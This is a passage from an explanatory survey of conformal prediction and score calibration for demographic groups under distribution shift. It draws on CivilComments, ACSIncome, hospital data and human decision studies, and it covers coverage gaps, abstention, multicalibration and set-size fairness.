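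They also tested the method on a survey of medical care, with White and nonwhite patients as the two groups. Coverage was close to 90% in the worse-covered group, although the method had no access to the race of new patients. In another test, they predicted household wealth in urban and rural areas. Calibrating on only one type of area gave coverage as low as about 60%, while their method kept coverage close to the target.

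This approach suits the hidden groups in CivilComments and ACSIncome, but it protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups in the calibration data. It offers no guarantee for a new group or for a group whose members have changed.

### When the groups themselves change

A hospital study shows how the two kinds of change can occur together. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts deaths among intensive care patients from their first day of records. One of its datasets has 106,488 patients from 82 US hospitals. The researchers calibrated in some hospitals and tested in others, and grouped patients by whether a particular measurement had been recorded.

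In a conference abstract on the same work, You, Ou and Shi report that the standard method reached 90% coverage on average but only 82% in a subgroup with few missing measurements. They divide such a gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the group's scores and everyone else's in the calibration hospitals, which exists before the population changes. The second is the change in the group's scores between the calibration hospitals and the new ones.

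Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and a common threshold covers 85% of a group in the calibration hospitals and 82% in the new ones. Of the eight-point shortfall in the new hospitals, five points come from sharing a threshold with other groups and three come from a shift within the group. Calibrating the group separately removes the five points but leaves roughly three.

The full study compares several ways of calibrating. The table shows the larger of the two groups' absolute deviations from 90%, averaged over many assignments of hospitals or care units. The second dataset comes from six care units in one hospital.

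| Test population | Model | Common threshold | Separate by measurement | Separate by predicted risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New hospitals | Logistic regression | 4.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| New hospitals | Boosted trees | 2.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| New hospitals | Neural network | 2.9 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| New care unit | Logistic regression | 8.3 points | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |
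| New care unit | Boosted trees | 6.0 points | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| New care unit | Neural network | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 3.8 points |

Separate thresholds helped in all six cases, but deviations of 1.7 to 5.2 points remained, partly because of chance and probably partly because of within-group shift. According to the abstract, the method halves the largest gap across hospitals, but in the full study that gap shrinks by 12% to 48%, and for boosted trees the reduction could be zero.

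Dividing patients into three levels of predicted risk usually worked better than dividing them by the measurement, even though the table reports coverage by measurement. This may be because patients with similar predicted risks have similar scores in every hospital, while the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients within a measurement group differs between hospitals.

Combining the test hospitals also made the results look better. A group with 84% coverage in one hospital and 96% in another of the same size has a combined coverage of 90%, although it is six points off in both. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit of separate thresholds shrank for all three models, and the common threshold did better for boosted trees.

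The same could happen in ACSIncome. Coverage for Black workers could be 90% across 31 states combined and much lower in some of them. Separate tables by race and by state would not reveal this, so a test of real population change should report coverage for each race within each state where the sample is large enough.

### Which models fail when conditions change?

The COVID-19 pandemic caused much larger coverage failures. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) covers eight supply chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of a sale. Lee trained boosted trees on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives averages over 50 training runs.

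| Task | Importance of the top input | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms of an item | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
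| Delivery terms of a sale | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. A better warning sign was the top input's share of all the inputs' influence on the model's predictions. This share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields. Lee suggests treating a share above 40% as a warning, but this cut-off comes from the eight supply chain tasks, and the sales office model exceeded it without losing coverage.

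Two of the three worst failures, on shipping conditions and sales group, occurred because the models relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. The inputs in ACSIncome, such as age and occupation, recur every year, so a failure this large is less likely there.

Lee's results average over all cases and don't show coverage by group. The external datasets include neither CivilComments nor ACSIncome, and the main analysis leaves out tasks with three or fewer labels because they behave differently. The warning sign also worked much less well for neural networks, with a correlation of 0.43. The study therefore gives no reason to assume that a toxicity classifier such as DistilBERT would keep its coverage after a similar shock.

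Adaptive conformal inference recovered much of the lost average coverage in the three worst tasks, but often with prediction sets too large to be informative. For the sales group, the sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible labels.

### Using a few labels from the new population

If the relation between inputs and answers can change in any way, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a new expression appears in comments about Muslims. In one population it is harmless and in another it is a slur, but the unlabelled comments are identical in both. A method that returns {non-toxic} for these comments would have 0% coverage on them in the second population. To keep coverage high in both, it has to give nearly all of them both labels.

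A modest number of new labels removes this obstacle for average coverage, because standard calibration on a random labeled sample from the new population restores the guarantee. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses some of these labels to find where the old model fails.

1. Divide the new labelled cases into two parts.
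2. On the first part, record whether the old model's top label is correct. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the inputs and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. With two possible labels, give the old model's top label the audit model's estimated probability of being correct, and give the other label the rest.
4. Calibrate these new probabilities on the second part.

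For example, a toxicity classifier might call a comment non-toxic with 97% confidence, while the audit model estimates that the classifier is right about only 60% of such comments. The probabilities become 60% for non-toxic and 40% for toxic, so the prediction set is more likely to contain both labels. The classifier does not have to be retrained. Another version keeps the original scores but uses Gibbs and colleagues' regression for overlapping groups to require 90% coverage both above and below several levels of estimated reliability.

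Zhou and colleagues tested the method on images of tissue that may contain tumours. They trained the old model on one hospital's images, then mixed in 10% from another hospital and used between 200 and 2,000 new labels. All methods reached 90% coverage on average, but the standard method covered too few of the images on which the old model was unreliable. The audit method improved coverage of those images with sets about as large as the standard method's, while retraining the model produced needlessly large sets.

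The guarantee for unreliable cases depends heavily on the audit model. For the second version, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage among truly unreliable cases is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases on the wrong side) ÷ (share of truly unreliable cases).

If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, a 90% target guarantees only 68% coverage. Actual coverage may be much higher, but errors in the audit model can greatly weaken the guarantee.

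The audit method also groups cases by reliability, not by identity. It can help a minority whose cases the old model often gets wrong, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for that minority. A direct guarantee requires newly labelled cases from that group, and a random sample contains few of them. At the WILDS test set's proportions, 500 random comments would include about two toxic comments that mention other religions. Calibrating a 90% target separately for this group requires at least nine such comments, which would mean labelling about 2,300 random comments on average.

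## Do confidence scores and abstention hold up on the same data?

Many classifiers report a probability instead of a prediction set, for example a 30% chance that a comment is toxic. These scores can be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another. Simple corrections of the scores often worked about as well as methods designed for many groups. A classifier can also use its scores to abstain when confidence is low. On CivilComments, abstaining raised average accuracy but did not reliably help the group with the lowest accuracy. Language models tested on census records in 2024 ranked people by income fairly well, but most of their probabilities were far off.

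### Calibrated overall, wrong for two groups

A score is calibrated if, among all cases with the score r, a share r has the outcome in question:

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, also give the stricter version for groups, which requires the same among the members of every group g:

P(Y = 1 | score = r, group = g) = r.

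Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 comments a score of 0.3. Half mention group A and half mention group B. If 200 of the A comments and 100 of the B comments are toxic, the overall share is 30%, which matches the score. But the share is 40% for A and 20% for B, so the score is ten percentage points too low for A and ten too high for B.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bins by score, then averages the absolute gap between the average score and the share of positive outcomes in each bin, weighted by bin size. In the example, the error is zero overall and ten points in each group.

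A calibrated score can also be useless. If every comment in CivilComments received a score of 11.3%, the overall toxic share, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. But on the official test set, they would be about 20 points too low for comments that mention Black people and two points too high for those that mention Christians.

Risk scores in lending have similar errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) trained a risk model on the data a lender used, without race or gender as inputs. The model's scores tended to underestimate how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women.

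In CivilComments, calibration within groups makes sense for the eight identities but not for the sixteen groups, which split each identity by label. Every comment in a toxic group is toxic, so a calibrated score would have to be 1 for all of them. Good calibration for comments about Muslims therefore doesn't show how much abuse of Muslims a classifier misses.

### What happens when a classifier abstains

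Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold. The share of cases that get an answer is the answer rate. (Jones and colleagues call it coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets.)

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" tests classifiers trained on five datasets: CivilComments, celebrity photos, bird photos, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences. It divides CivilComments into four groups by whether a comment is labeled toxic and whether it mentions Christianity. Toxic comments that mention Christianity are the smallest group, with 2,446 of 269,038 training comments, and classifiers tend to be least accurate on them. Comments that mention Christianity are less often toxic than others, and a classifier that relies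 on this pattern misses the toxic ones.

A higher threshold raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the effect on the worst group varied:

- On celebrity photos, its accuracy fell.
- On CivilComments, bird photos and X-rays, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It never rose by much, except at very low answer rates, where the estimates are noisy.
- On sentence pairs, answering only half of the cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group improved from 77% to 95%.

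Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst-performing group.

### Which score distributions widen the gap

The effect depends on how confident a classifier is when it is right and when it is wrong. If p is the probability of the predicted label, Jones and colleagues define confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 1 at 88%. The margin of a case is the confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the classifier abstains on all cases with margins between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is

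P(margin ≥ τ) ÷ [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

The table shows an invented population in which group A makes up 80% and groups B and C make up 10% each. Margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 in A, 0.25 in B and −0.25 in C. The threshold is 1. The last column applies to the hypothetical classifier that ignores groups when it abstains.

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered cases | Same, abstention ignores groups |
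|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| B | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% | 78.7% |
| C | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 62.4% |
| Everyone | 77.3% | 48.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

Average accuracy rises by 12 points. Group B also improves, but the gap between A and B widens from 24 to 27 points. In group C, the classifier is wrong more often than right, and its confident answers are wrong even more often.

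Jones and colleagues prove a result for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. Raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% without abstention, and never raises it if it is below 50%.

A group above 50% can still gain less than it would from abstention that ignores groups. Abstention starts with borderline cases, where the classifier is right about half the time, so the worst group needs a large share of such cases to catch up. To do at least as well as with the hypothetical classifier at every threshold, it must satisfy

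(density of its margins at zero) ÷ (density for everyone else) ≥ (its error rate) ÷ (error rate for everyone else).

If A and B were the only groups, B's error rate would be 2.5 times A's, but its density at zero would be only 1.6 times A's. In simulations with normal distributions, Jones and colleagues found that groups rarely meet this condition. A larger initial gap in errors makes the condition harder to meet.

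One remedy is to reduce the gap before abstaining. When Jones and colleagues trained with group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, abstention raised worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, at a rate similar to the hypothetical classifier's. Two groups in CivilComments improved only slowly, perhaps because of noisy labels. This anomaly largely disappeared when the comments that only 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic were removed.

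Like low coverage in the toxic groups, the CivilComments result does not prove that the scores are wrong. Suppose 1,000 comments each have a 5% chance of being toxic, another 100 each have a 60% chance, and a classifier reports exactly these probabilities. Its accuracy is 91.8% overall and 54.5% on toxic comments. If it abstains below 80% confidence, it answers only the first 1,000, always with "non-toxic". Accuracy on the comments it answers rises to 95% overall and falls to 0% on toxic comments.

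This cannot happen with groups that do not depend on the label, such as race and sex in ACSIncome, if the score is calibrated within each group. In every group, at least 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence or more would then be right.

Later work also examines which groups get answers when a model can abstain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in underrepresented groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that limits errors in every group, but notes that a group with a structurally high error rate will still get fewer answers. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from broader groups to make predictions for small ones, and abstaining only when the data rule out every consistent prediction.

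### When do scores need correcting for many groups?

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The original algorithm finds a group and score range where the average score is off by more than a set tolerance, shifts those scores, and repeats until no such errors remain. BatchMVP makes similar corrections to the thresholds of prediction sets.

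In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. They measured the worst group's calibration error and compared the results with those of ordinary training and simpler corrections.

They used 195,665 Californian records from ACSIncome and nine overlapping groups, including women, Black women, Asian people and seniors. For CivilComments, they used the eight identities and five complements, such as comments that do not mention Muslims. Their identity groups differ from those in WILDS. They count only 8,448 comments about Black people in the entire dataset, but the official test split alone has 4,872, so they probably used a stricter rule for membership.

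On ACSIncome, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression by at most one percentage point. It helped much more with models whose initial probabilities were poor. Across the five tabular datasets, it almost always lowered the worst-group error of support vector machines, single decision trees and naive Bayes by five points or more. Simpler corrections often worked about as well.

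One such correction is isotonic regression. It replaces each score with the frequency observed among labelled cases with similar scores, while making sure that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. It uses no group information. On CivilComments, it gave the best result for a DistilBERT classifier:

| Correction | Calibration error in the worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
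| None | 6.0 points | 91.5% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 4.3 points | 91.5% |
| Newer multicalibration algorithms | 4.3 points | 91.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.2 points | 91.6% |

These results are averages over three splits, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the ranking of the three corrections is tentative. A single correction can help every group if the classifier errs in the same direction for all of them. It can't fix the earlier example, where A and B comments have the same score but need opposite changes.

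Correcting by group was clearly better in some other tests. On Amazon reviews, with groups defined by words such as "book" or "food", the original multicalibration algorithm cut the worst-group error from 9.4 to 4.7 points, while isotonic regression cut it only to 7.8. Multicalibration improved the worst group in five of six combinations of large models and text or image datasets, and isotonic regression did so in four.

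Ordinary training may often be enough because calibration errors increase the loss that training minimises. In the example with A and B, changing the scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.2 would lower the average squared error by 0.01, so a model flexible enough to make this change would tend to learn it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) makes this argument mathematically. The argument assumes the model can tell the groups apart, which is easy in ACSIncome because race and sex are inputs.

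Chance may also obscure some of the benefit. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score has a measured calibration error of up to about 1/√n in a group of n test cases. Hansen and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, which left about 259 cases in ACSIncome's American Indian group, so chance alone could produce an error of about six percentage points for that group. Their main measure smooths the scores instead of using bins, which reduces but does not remove the problem.

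Multicalibration needs labelled data that could otherwise go into training, and searching for good settings on 100,000 examples took one to two hours. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard correction first and checking the worst group.

That check matters because some standard corrections can make calibration worse. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) applied corrections to a model that predicted laptop ownership from American Community Survey data. Isotonic regression lowered a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to 0.406.

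If only a few large groups matter, another option is to calibrate each one separately. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) did this for men and women in the Californian ACSIncome data, then turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions. On new data, the share of predicted high earners who were high earners differed between the sexes by an average of only 0.5 percentage points.

### Census records in words

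Cruz and colleagues tested whether language models can give calibrated probabilities without training on the task. They used their software, folktexts, to turn each ACSIncome record into a short description of a person, including age, occupation and education. They then asked the model whether the person's income was above $50,000.

They obtained the probability in two ways. With multiple-choice prompts, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "A" and "B" and averaged over both orders of the options. With numeric prompts, they asked the model to state a probability between 0 and 1.

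The test covered 17 models and 160,000 records from 2018. Some of the models were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The table shows the calibration error for some of the 17 models and for two conventional models trained on 1.5 million records.

| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 20 points | 27 points |
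| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 27 points | 25 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 17 points | 13 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 21 points | 11 points |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 24 points | 5 points |
| Logistic regression | 3 points | – |
| Boosted trees | 0 points | – |

With multiple-choice prompts, base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average before instruction tuning and overconfident by 22 points after. Numeric prompts improved calibration for most instruction-tuned models.

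Many models still ranked people well by income. With multiple-choice prompts, GPT-4o mini gave a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner 85% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90% for boosted trees.

Cruz and colleagues also compared calibration for White, Black and Asian people. The differences were largest in the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which on average scored Black people 17 and 13 points lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The other models had smaller differences, and numeric prompts reduced them for GPT-4o mini.

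Base models tended to err in the other direction, favouring Black people relative to the other two groups. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the spread of the scores causes this. If one group's true rate is 50%, another's is 30%, and everyone gets a score of 40%, the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Scores pushed towards 0 and 100% have the opposite effect. Of the ten inputs, race influenced the scores least, so a model can produce racial differences while making little direct use of race.

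### Newer language models

Later tests, most of them on other data, also found poor calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 datasets. The models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated, but more confident predictions tended to be more accurate. Such scores can still help decide when to abstain, as long as the threshold is set using labelled cases rather than the stated percentages.

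*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) includes newer models. The stated probabilities had a calibration error of 32 points for GPT-5-mini and 29 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Isotonic regression reduced these errors to 5 and 4 points. But the average squared error of the corrected scores was about 0.25 for both models, the same as answering "50%" every time, so the scores gave almost no information about individual cases.

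In 2026, Liu and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of people from ACSIncome. They asked it to choose an income bracket, with a prediction set as a hint, rather than state a probability.

Group differences also appear when groups are defined by language rather than race or sex. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which studies African languages, cites a finding that a single confidence threshold accepts English requests more often than requests in other languages.

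### Benchmark data in training text

ACSIncome and CivilComments are public, so a language model may have seen the test cases and their answers during training. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) demonstrates this risk with UCI Adult, the predecessor of ACSIncome. Given the file's first rows, GPT-4 reproduced the next seven exactly. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), points out that such a model has in effect been fitted to the test set.

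A model that cannot recite a dataset may still have learned from it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), recitation tests found almost no memorisation of the Adult dataset in any of the models, but the paper's method found signs of contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviews five papers that tested language models on public tables, none of which checked for contamination. It also cites evidence that contamination matters most when column names and values are meaningful words, as they are in the descriptions Folktexts gives models.

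The models that Cruz and colleagues tested seem unlikely to have memorised many incomes. The ten inputs leave much of a person's income unexplained, so a model that had memorised the answers could be far more accurate than boosted trees, which reached 82%. None of the language models exceeded 78%. Newer models would need the same check.

Contamination can also make a coverage test misleading. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of the public records, and a researcher calibrates prediction sets for 90% coverage on some of the public records and tests them on others. The two samples are exchangeable, so coverage is 90%. But all the misses fall on the half that the model has not memorised, where coverage is 80%. New people resemble that half, so their coverage would be about 80%.

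The best protection against memorisation is to test on data published after the model's training ended. This is possible for ACSIncome because the Census Bureau releases new survey responses every year. Changes in incomes over time can also lower accuracy, so a researcher should run the same test on a conventional model trained on the old data. If the language model loses much more accuracy on the new records than the conventional model does, memorisation is a likely cause. This test isn't possible for CivilComments, because the plugin that collected its comments closed in 2017.

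## Does equal coverage mean equal treatment?

With equal coverage, prediction sets contain the true answer equally often in every group. They may still be much less useful for one group, because a method can reach 90% coverage for a minority by giving its members very large sets. In experiments where people used prediction sets to make decisions, equalising coverage made the benefits less equal. Some researchers therefore want to equalise set sizes instead. But equal sizes can hide real differences in predictability, and they have not reliably produced equal benefits.

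### The case for equal coverage

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed equal coverage as a way to treat groups fairly. In one of its examples, a college receives a predicted range of grades for each applicant. Suppose ranges labeled 90% contain the true grade for 90% of applicants in one group but only 75% in another. A college that trusts the label will be too confident about the second group's grades. With equal coverage, the ranges contain the true grade for 90% of applicants in both groups, and wider ranges show where the predictions are less certain.

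This standard also separates prediction from policy, because it requires an accurate statement of uncertainty and leaves the decision to the college. Common fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions conflict with one another, and Romano and colleagues cite an argument that these criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

One test used a survey of 15,656 people to predict how much medical care each person used. Prediction intervals of one fixed width covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Calibrating the intervals separately for each group brought coverage to about 90% for both, but made the intervals 15% wider for white people than for non-white people (on a logarithmic scale).

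Romano and colleagues answer the objection that unequal interval widths are themselves unfair by arguing that hiding the difference would be worse. A wide interval for one group can prompt someone to collect more data or find better inputs for that group. The researchers' ideal is equal coverage with equal widths, reached by improving the predictions.

### Reaching 90% without answering

When there are only two labels, a method can meet the coverage target by returning both, which gives the user no answer. The invented numbers below are for a toxicity classifier with 90% coverage in both groups.

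| | Other comments | Comments that mention Muslims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Both labels | 0 | 800 |
| One label, correct | 8,100 | 100 |
| One label, wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when giving one label | 90% | 50% |

For comments that mention Muslims, the method either gives both labels or does no better than a coin toss. The average set size over all comments hides this problem because it is only 1.08 labels. Splitting the comments about Muslims by toxicity would not reveal it either. If the method picks the 200 comments and their labels at random, coverage is 90% for both toxic and harmless comments.

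A news site that sends two-label comments to a moderator would have to review 80% of the comments about Muslims and none of the others. Hiding these comments until a moderator reviewed them would delay a lot of harmless discussion about Muslims, while publishing them immediately would leave abuse online in the meantime.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that the set of all possible answers always satisfies the coverage condition. Coverage can therefore rule methods out, but choosing among the rest requires another measure, such as set size. The same problem arises in criminal justice, where *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) points out that a set containing both outcomes does not specify which forecast is correct.

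A defender of equal coverage can argue that two-label sets often reflect real uncertainty. Suppose a classifier is right about 70% of a group's comments, but only about half of the 40% it is least certain about. Adding the second label to that 40% raises coverage to 90%. The other 60% keep a single label, which is right about 83% of the time. Users get single labels for fewer comments, but those labels are more reliable. Coverage alone cannot distinguish this method from the one in the table, so a test on CivilComments should also report, for each group, how many comments get a single label and how often that label is right.

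### People making decisions with prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to equal benefits for the groups that people make decisions about. They predicted that it would lead to unequal benefits. Equalising coverage tends to add labels to the sets of a group that is difficult for the model to classify and remove labels from those of an easy group. Earlier research had found that set size affects people's accuracy more than coverage does, so they expected the easy group, with its smaller sets, to benefit most.

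The researchers recruited 600 paid participants online, 200 for each of three tasks:

- identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 options, with groups by apparent age)
- identify a person's occupation from a short biography (10 options, with groups by gender)
- identify the emotion in a voice recording (8 options, with groups by the speaker's gender).

In each task, 50 participants worked without help. Three other groups of 50 each saw one kind of prediction set, made with a common threshold, with separate thresholds for each demographic group, or with a method that fixes the average set size. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage. After 20 practice cases, each participant gave 50 answers, for a total of 30,000 across all tasks.

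Cresswell and colleagues measured benefit as the factor by which help raised the odds of a correct answer, adjusted for the difficulty of the case. If help raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, the odds rise from 3 to 4, a factor of 1.33. The benefit ratio in the table is this factor for the group that gained most, divided by the factor for the group that gained least. A ratio of 1 means equal benefit.

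| Task | Gap in labels per set, common threshold | Same, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, common threshold | Same, separate thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher with sets from the common threshold than without help, and 9% lower with sets from separate thresholds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising either the average set size or the share of sets with a single label. Both were much more closely related to equal benefits than coverage was.

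The experiment is good evidence that equal coverage does not guarantee equal benefits, but weaker evidence for equalizing set sizes instead. In the biography task, the method with a fixed average set size gave men and women sets that differed by only 0.01 labels on average, yet its benefit ratio was 1.34, about the same as with separate thresholds.

Chance can also raise the ratio, because the larger factor is always divided by the smaller, so the result is never below 1. If three quarters of answers are correct and all answers are independent, two groups with equal benefits would typically show a ratio of about 1.1. The ratios for separate thresholds, 1.33 and 1.28, are each about two standard errors above 1. The main evidence is the consistent pattern across three tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

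Another objection is that any difference in improvement counts as unfair under this ratio, even when the group with lower accuracy improves more and the gap narrows. A complete comparison would also report each group's final accuracy.

### Language models in place of people

Liu and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the human study, ran the main follow-up, so it is not fully independent. They repeated the three tasks with language models as the decision-makers and added ACSIncome. Separate thresholds again made benefits less equal in the original tasks. The benefit ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.38 for photographs and from 1.11 to 1.79 for voices, but only from 1.07 to 1.08 for biographies.

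On ACSIncome, a language model chose one of ten income brackets for each of 10,000 people, with groups by race.

| Help given | Accuracy | Gap in brackets per set | Benefit ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.7% | – | – |
| Common threshold | 20.4% | 0.26 | 1.19 |
| Separate thresholds by race | 14.9% | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Thresholds by cluster of brackets | 18.7% | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Nearly fixed set size | 15.0% | 0.01 | 1.20 |

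Liu and colleagues favour setting thresholds by cluster, a method that groups income brackets of similar difficulty and applies the same thresholds to every race. Across four tasks and five methods, they found that benefits tended to be more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, but less equal when gaps in coverage were smaller.

The ACSIncome results fit this pattern poorly. The method with almost identical set sizes had a higher benefit ratio than separate thresholds, which had the largest gap in set size. Accuracy was also low with separate thresholds, so the help was almost worthless even though the benefits were slightly more equal than with the common threshold.

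Even with the best help, the language model was right for only 20.4% of people, while the top choice of the classifier that produced the sets was right for 31.0%. The printed prompts with a prediction set also include the person's race, but the one without help does not, so part of the measured benefit by race may come from that extra information.

The agreement with the human study depends partly on a statistical adjustment for how often the model chose an answer from the set. Without the adjustment, the biography result reverses, with a ratio of 1.27 for the common threshold and 1.10 for separate ones. Liu and colleagues cite this mismatch with the human results as a reason for the adjustment, so the match on this task is not independent confirmation.

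Despite these findings, *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, published in 2026, aims for equal coverage, while acknowledging that this goal can require larger prediction sets.

### When one group is harder to predict

The strongest argument against equal set sizes is that some groups may really be harder to predict. Suppose incomes among people with the same record are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in group A and $20,000 in group B. To cover 90% of incomes, even a perfect model needs a range about $33,000 wide for group A and $66,000 wide for group B.

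If the groups are equally large, giving everyone a range about $52,000 wide also produces 90% coverage overall, but 99% in A and 81% in B. This range overstates the uncertainty for A and understates it for B, where a lender or employer is more likely to make a mistake.

The medical survey shows a similar effect. Romano and colleagues replaced fixed-width intervals with conformalized quantile regression, which accounts for uncertainty better by adapting the width to each person. Even a common threshold then covered about 90% of both groups, but the widths became less equal, with intervals 22% wider for white people.

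However, a group can be hard to predict because of which inputs people chose to record. Romano and colleagues note that if past work concentrated on one group, the available inputs may suit that group best. In ACSIncome, for example, adding English proficiency removed most of the accuracy lost when researchers applied a Californian model to Puerto Rico. In CivilComments, wide disagreement among raters could have the same effect as missing inputs. A larger prediction set can therefore accurately reflect the limits of the model's data rather than a trait of the people in the group.

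An overall comparison of set sizes can also mislead. Suppose group A's sets contain on average 3.5 income brackets for people without a degree and 6.5 for graduates, compared with 3 and 6 in group B. A has larger sets at both education levels. But if 20% of A and 80% of B are graduates, the overall averages are 4.1 for A and 5.4 for B, so A appears better off.

*Tilted Mondrian* found reversals of this kind in census data, with income divided into five brackets and people divided by race and level of education. Reweighting the groups to give them similar distributions of model predictions reduced a measure of the conflict by about 95% in every year from 2014 to 2018, so most of the conflict came from differences in the groups' makeup. Anyone planning to equalise average set sizes on ACSIncome should first compare people with similar education or similar predictions.

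Equal coverage by race can also hide gaps within education levels. With separate thresholds by race, coverage in the paper's tests on 2018 data still differed by 3.3 points between groups at one level of education. Adjusting the scores within education levels reduced the largest gap to 2.4 points and barely changed the size of the prediction sets.

### Controlling other gaps between groups

Fairness can also mean equal coverage among people with the same true answer. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes this standard and finds that it generally conflicts with equal coverage for whole groups. Suppose prediction sets cover 80% of toxic comments and 91% of non-toxic ones, whichever identity they mention. Given the share of toxic comments for each identity in the CivilComments test set, coverage would be 87.5% for comments that mention Black people and 90.0% for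 those that mention Christians. Reaching 90% in all sixteen groups would satisfy both standards, but it is harder to achieve.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, let the user choose a criterion and the largest acceptable gap. The criteria differ in whose prediction sets they compare:

- **Demographic parity** compares how often a label appears in the sets of each group.
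- **Equal opportunity** compares this only among people for whom the label is true.
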